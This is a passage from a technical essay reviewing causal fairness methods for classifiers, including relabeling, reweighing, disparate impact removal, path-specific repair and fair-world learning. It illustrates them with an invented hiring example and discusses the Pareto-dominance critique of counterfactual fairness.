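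4. By step 2, this is also the gap of h* among real applicants. So if |DE_D* + ε*| is at most τ, then

P(|DE_Mh*| ≤ τ + t) ≥ 1 − δ(t).

This is their Corollary 1. Relabeling makes DE_D* small but does not limit ε*. For the classifier that does not use the group as an input, DE_D* is 0 and ε* is 0.22.

As in Theorem 1, the sum DE_D* + ε* is the gap in the classifier's own hiring rates, so the edited labels cancel out of the condition. Relabeling matters only because it can lead the learning algorithm to choose a different classifier. Massaging ranks all the applicants before it picks whose label to change, so the new labels are not independent draws from any model. The guarantee still holds, because the labels cancel out and δ(t) allows for every classifier that the algorithm could have chosen.

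### Editing the inputs

Some methods change more than the labels. Zhang and colleagues include reweighing among them, although it changes only how much each record counts. To equalize the hiring rates, reweighing gives more weight to a0 applicants who were hired and less to those who were not, and does the reverse in a1. Because hired applicants are more likely to have degrees, this raises the share of graduates in a0 from 38 to 44 percent and lowers it in a1 from 62 to 58 percent. If a classifier predicts hiring for every graduate, the gap between the groups' predicted hiring rates is 0.14 in the weighted data but 0.24 among real applicants. Step 2 of the argument fails because M* and M differ in education as well as in hiring.

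In 2015, Feldman, Friedler and colleagues proposed disparate impact removal, a method that edits the inputs until nobody could use them to predict the protected attribute. A crude version for the employer would edit the degree column so that half of each group has a degree. It would add a degree to 120 randomly chosen a0 files and delete one from 120 a1 files. A classifier trained on this column alone hires everyone with a degree, so the edited files show no gap in hiring rates between the groups. But new applicants' degrees are unedited, so the gap among them is again 0.24.

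The employer could, however, edit each new application in the same way. It would add a degree, with probability 120/620 (19 percent), to an a0 application that lacks one, and delete the degree from an a1 graduate's application with the same probability. The classifier would then receive the same mix of inputs as in the check, and the gap would be zero. The edit and the classifier together form a rule that turns an applicant's real attributes into a decision, and that rule operates on M.

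Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that preprocessing methods should modify only the labels to guarantee nondiscrimination is too strong, because their corollary gives only a sufficient condition. Their argument works whenever the distribution of the classifier's inputs within each group is the same in use as it was in the check. The objection does not apply to Feldman and colleagues' method if they meant users to transform new data too, but it does apply to reweighing, which provides no way to adjust a single new application. With any method, the employer can avoid the problem by checking the finished classifier on unedited files.

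To edit new applications, the employer must know each applicant's group and treat identical files differently because of it. In the example, an a0 applicant without a degree has a 19 percent chance of getting the job, while an a1 applicant without one has no chance. A court might well regard this as disparate treatment.

### The two-phase method and its test

Because removing discrimination from the labels does not guarantee that the predictions will be free of it, Zhang and colleagues propose a two-phase method. The employer first relabels the data until |DE_D*| is at most τ. It then trains the classifier h* and, if |DE_D* + ε*| is above τ, corrects the classifier's predictions.

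Zhang and colleagues correct the predictions with a simple algorithm called RandomFlip. The classifier that leaves out the group hires 70 more people from a1 than count as hired in the relabeled files, and 150 fewer from a0. RandomFlip could reject each of the classifier's 420 hires from a1 with probability 70/420, and hire each of the 800 people the classifier rejected from a0 with probability 150/800. On average, 350 people from each group would then get the job. Most of the 150 additional hires would have no degree, because 620 of the 800 rejected applicants have none. They chose RandomFlip to test their theory and note that existing methods for balancing error rates could replace it.

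They tested the method with decision trees and a τ of 0.05 on the simulated Adult population described earlier, where the true effect of sex on income is 0.13. For comparison, they repeated the process with disparate impact removal instead of massaging.

| Average over 100 samples | 500 records | 2,000 records | 10,000 records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relabeled data | 0.004 | 0.001 | 0.0002 |
| Predictions after relabeling alone | 0.068 | 0.067 | 0.061 |
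| Predictions after relabeling and correction | 0.015 | 0.016 | 0.013 |
| Data with edited inputs | 0.0002 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Predictions after editing inputs and correction | 0.092 | 0.095 | 0.107 |

Relabeling alone roughly halved the discrimination in the predictions but left the average above the threshold, and larger samples hardly helped. With edited inputs, most of the original effect remained in the predictions, although the edited data looked almost perfectly fair, with measured discrimination falling from 0.13 to 0.001. That measure compares only the labels of men and women, so the software must have changed the labels as well as the inputs. The comparison is therefore between two datasets with fair labels, one of which also has altered inputs.

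Results varied widely around these averages from sample to sample. After relabeling alone, the standard deviation at 10,000 records was about 0.057, so many of the classifiers met the threshold and others missed it by a wide margin. With the correction and 500 records, it was about 0.03. If the results were roughly normally distributed, about one classifier in seven would still have exceeded 0.05. Zhang and colleagues report no accuracy figures for this experiment, so we can't tell from it whether the correction made the predictions less accurate.

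### Repairing particular paths

*A Causal Framework for Discovering and Removing Direct and Indirect Discrimination*, an earlier paper by the same researchers, tried to remove only the effects they considered unjustified. Sex was the protected attribute and marital status the redlining attribute. In the Adult data, the direct effect of sex on income was 0.025 and the indirect effect through marital status was 0.175. In the Dutch census of 2001, with occupation as the outcome, the direct effect was 0.220 and the indirect effect 0.001. With the threshold τ at 0.05, the first dataset contained only indirect discrimination and the second only direct.

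Their repair replaces the outcome's probabilities, P(y | parents of Y), with new ones, P′. A quadratic program, which minimizes a sum of squares under linear constraints, chooses P′ as follows:

- minimize Σ (P′(v) − P(v))² over all combinations v of the variables, so that the repaired data stay close to the original;
- keep the direct and the indirect effect at or below τ, whichever group they favor;
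- keep every probability at or above zero, and make the probabilities of the possible outcomes add up to 1.

The researchers then generate a new dataset from the repaired model. They tested the repair on the Adult data by training classifiers on repaired records and measuring both effects in predictions for other records. The results for support vector machines were:

| Method | Direct, training data | Indirect, training data | Direct, predictions | Indirect, predictions | Accuracy |
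|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic program | 0.013 | 0.049 | 0.023 | 0.041 | 80.5% |
| Editing inputs | 0.001 | 0.050 | 0.005 | 0.167 | 81.5% |
| Local massaging | −0.142 | 0.288 | −0.124 | 0.271 | 76.8% |

Again, editing the inputs removed discrimination from the training data, but the predictions were discriminatory. Local massaging, a variant that relabels people within subgroups, created a direct effect against men, much as massaging made the invented employer's classifier discriminate against a1.

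The paper concludes that its repair ensures fair predictions because classifiers learn the relationship that the program has edited. A later journal version, *Causal Modeling-Based Discrimination Discovery and Removal* by Zhang, Wu and Wu, contradicts this. On the Dutch census, the repair lowered the direct effect in the data to 0.049, but the direct effect in the predictions was 0.059 for logistic regression and between 0.098 and 0.103 for three other kinds of classifier. Zhang, Wu and Wu call the remaining discrimination significant and leave its removal to future work.

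This can happen with the invented employer's data. Suppose that degrees are a justified criterion, so only the direct effect has to fall, from 0.10 to 0.05. The quadratic program achieves this with small changes to all eight hiring probabilities. For graduates from region 0, the probability rises from 45 to 47.6 percent in a0 and falls from 55 to 52.9 percent in a1. None of the eight probabilities crosses one half, so a classifier that predicts the more likely decision makes exactly the same decisions as before, with a direct effect of 0.18. With a tolerance of zero, the probability for a0 graduates from region 0 would have risen just above one half, and the classifier would have hired every graduate, with no direct effect.

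When a path-specific effect isn't identifiable, the first version of the repair deletes arrows into the outcome until the effect is identifiable. Nabi and Shpitser (2017), in *Fair Inference on Outcomes*, called this "redefining success", because a repair based on a model known to be wrong may not make anything fair in reality. The journal version instead limits the effect's highest possible value. With education as the redlining attribute in the Adult data, the indirect effect could be anywhere from −0.114 to 0.361. The new method lowered the upper limit to 0.05 and distorted the data less than deleting arrows did.

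### Why the two Adult results cannot be compared

The direct and indirect effects in the path-specific study add up to 0.200, whereas the later experiment started from a total effect of 0.13. The larger figure does not mean that the first study found more discrimination.

The sum of 0.200 is not a total effect. It omits paths that don't pass through marital status, such as one that runs only through education, and effects along those paths may favor women. Also, as noted earlier, direct and indirect effects measured in this way need not sum to the total effect.

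The 0.13 describes a model learned from the data, not the data themselves. If the learning algorithm misses an arrow, the model may not reproduce the gap in the records. This may have happened here, since Berarducci and colleagues found a gap of 17.4 percentage points in their version of the Adult data. The size of the dataset is also uncertain. The 2017 paper reports 65,123 records and the journal version 48,842, but the effects are identical. The difference of 16,281 is the size of the dataset's standard test file, so the 2017 count may include that file twice.

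### Learning a fair world

Nabi and Shpitser look for a "fair world", a distribution p* that is as close as possible to the real distribution p but in which the unfair path-specific effect is about zero. They point out that new people come from p, so a guarantee that holds in p* may not hold for them. For this reason, they criticize the path-specific repair for leaving new people's data unmodified.

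Corollary 1 answers most of this criticism. The quadratic program changes only the outcome's probabilities, so the inputs have the same distribution in p* as in p. The classifiers' predictions for the Dutch census still discriminate after this change, but the classifiers' errors can explain that without a mismatch between the two distributions.

The mismatch is a greater problem for Nabi and Shpitser's own method, which may also change how the protected attribute affects the mediators. A new applicant's real mediators then come from the wrong distribution, and their values in the fair world can't be uniquely determined. Nabi and Shpitser therefore average over all possible values. The invented employer would then give a graduate and a nongraduate from the same group and region the same score.

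The averaging discards a lot of information. In the Adult data, removing the direct effect of sex and its effects through marital status lowered accuracy from 82 to 72 percent, because the fair model predicted income from sex, age and nationality alone. Predicting a low income for everyone would have been more accurate, since about 76 percent of the people in the dataset have a low income. In the COMPAS data, constraining the outcome model to remove the direct effect of race lowered accuracy much less, from 67.8 to 66.4 percent.

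They accept the loss of information as unavoidable, since using everything known about a person can make a prediction discriminatory. But how much an analyst must discard depends on which equations the method changes. If it changes only the outcome's equation, the classifier can use every input. Nabi, Malinsky and Shpitser (2019) prove in *Optimal Training of Fair Predictive Models* that changing more equations brings p* closer to p. However, doing so makes some inputs unusable for new people.

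Their solution is to train on the old records and the new applications together and treat the new applicants' outcomes as missing data. The model then no longer has to average over the mediators, and its predictions become more accurate. But it must be refitted whenever new applications arrive, so an applicant's score can depend on who else has applied. The method also assumes that new and old applicants come from the same population. *Fair Risk Minimization under Causal Path-Specific Effect Constraints* (2024) keeps Nabi and Shpitser's view of fairness as a limit on effects along impermissible paths.

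Synthetic data can reintroduce the mismatch. *FAIRCAUSESYN* (Nagesh, Wang and Rahmani, 2025) used a language model to generate fictional patients based on the records of 299 people with heart failure, then trained a method designed for causal fairness on each dataset. The direct effect of sex on predicted death was −0.007 with the real records and −0.002 with the synthetic ones, a reduction of about 70 percent.

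Nagesh, Wang and Rahmani also report that the synthetic data deviate from the real data by less than 10 percent on the fairness measures. But the indirect effect of sex was −0.047 in the real data and −0.0002 in the synthetic data, so the language model had removed nearly all of it. In the terms used above, M* has different equations for the medical mediators. A hospital would need to know what a model trained on synthetic patients predicts for real ones, and they do not report testing this.

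### Whether fair policies leave everyone worse off

In *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022) argue that even if an employer solves all these problems and its decisions satisfy a causal definition of fairness, the result is usually a bad policy. They prove that almost every policy that satisfies one of several causal definitions, including counterfactual fairness, is strongly Pareto dominated, meaning that there is another policy within the budget that every decision maker would prefer.

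The main example is a college with 100,000 applicants. Race affects educational opportunities, which affect both preparation and test scores, and the college sees only race and test score. Counterfactual fairness requires the college to admit every applicant with the same probability, whatever their score. Other policies would produce more graduates and admit more students from the disadvantaged group.

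Suppose an applicant is of the kind most likely to be admitted. Counterfactual fairness requires her chance of admission to equal the average chance of the people she might have been in the other group. That average can equal the maximum only if all those people have the maximum chance. If any score is possible in the other group, every applicant must therefore have the same chance.

The same thing happens to the invented employer, even if one hidden factor determines education in either group. Among a1 graduates from region 0, 60 percent would also have a degree as members of a0, and 40 percent would not. All a0 graduates from that region would keep their degree in a1, so the two sets of graduates must have the same chance of a job. The average chance that a1 graduates would have in a0 then matches their actual chance only if a0 applicants without a degree have that chance too. The a1 applicants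 from region 0 without a degree would also lack one in a0, so they must have the same chance as well. A counterfactually fair employer may therefore distinguish between the regions but must ignore degrees.

Suppose that the employer has 700 jobs, and that 80 percent of graduates and 40 percent of other applicants would do the job well, regardless of group and region.

| Rule | Hired from a0 | Hires who would do the job well |
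|---|---|---|
| Equal chance for everyone | 350 | 420 |
| All 380 graduates from a0 and 320 from a1 | 380 | 560 |
| Graduates only, with an average total effect of zero | 335 | 560 |
| Lottery among all graduates, ignoring group | 266 | 560 |

The first rule is counterfactually fair, and the second is better in both columns. Giving the regions different chances doesn't help, because some other rule always hires more people from a0 and more people who would do the job well.

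The general theorem assumes that the decision makers agree on how to rank applicants within each group and on which applicants are worth accepting at all. They may differ only in such things as how much they value diversity. The theorem also assumes that the value of applicants varies smoothly, without large clumps of equally valuable people. "Almost every" refers to the possible distributions of applicants' attributes, so exceptions exist but require a coincidence.

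For path-specific fairness, including counterfactual fairness, the theorem also requires the definition to apply separately to at least two kinds of applicants. An efficient policy sets one cutoff for each group. With two groups, the budget and the fairness requirement for one kind of applicant fix both cutoffs, so the policy meets the requirement for another kind only by chance. The theorem therefore doesn't cover measures that average over the whole population, such as the total effect that Zhang and colleagues use. The third rule in the table satisfies such a measure and still selects only graduates.

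Nilforoshan and colleagues mention another exception, in which belonging to the other group would change everyone's test score by the same amount. The college could then satisfy counterfactual fairness without a lottery by setting cutoffs that differ by that amount. The researchers think real effects of race are rarely so uniform. They also note that the literature doesn't always distinguish predictions from decisions. Their result is about decisions, so it doesn't rule out using a counterfactually fair prediction as one consideration among several.

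The second rule is the better policy, but it may be illegal because it openly prefers one ethnic group. It hires every a0 graduate but only 52 percent of the a1 graduates. If the law forbids this, the employer has to ignore the group. The lottery among graduates then produces as many good workers as the second rule, but it hires only 266 people from a0, fewer than a lottery among all applicants. Neither lottery is better on both the number of good workers and the number of people hired from a0.

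*Unfair Utility Functions and First Steps Towards Improving Them* (2023) accepts that constraints such as equalized odds can produce dominated policies, but argues that the problem is the goal the policy pursues. If supervisors who favor a1 decide who counts as doing the job well, a policy that produces more "good" workers may only be better at satisfying the supervisors' prejudice. Constraining the decisions doesn't correct the goal. The paper also gives cases in which a policy seems unfair even though the protected attribute has no causal effect on the decision.

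Nilforoshan and colleagues propose that institutions choose policies by their expected consequences and include any preference for diversity among their goals. Institutions would still need causal models to predict the effects of each policy. Someone who objects to unequal treatment in itself will not accept this approach, however good its consequences.

*Double Fairness Policy Learning* (2026) examines whether a policy can be fair in both respects, so that a change of group would affect neither a person's chance of a decision nor her expected outcome. Let g1 be the advantage she would have from belonging to a1 if she gets the decision, and g0 the advantage if she doesn't. If she gets the decision with probability p in either group, her expected outcome is the same in both only if

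p·g1 + (1 − p)·g0 = 0.

This is impossible if one group does better than the other under both decisions. If one group does better under one decision and the other group does better under the other, exactly one value of p works. The paper proves that there is therefore at most one doubly fair policy, so an institution that insists on both kinds of fairness cannot also choose the policy with the best results.
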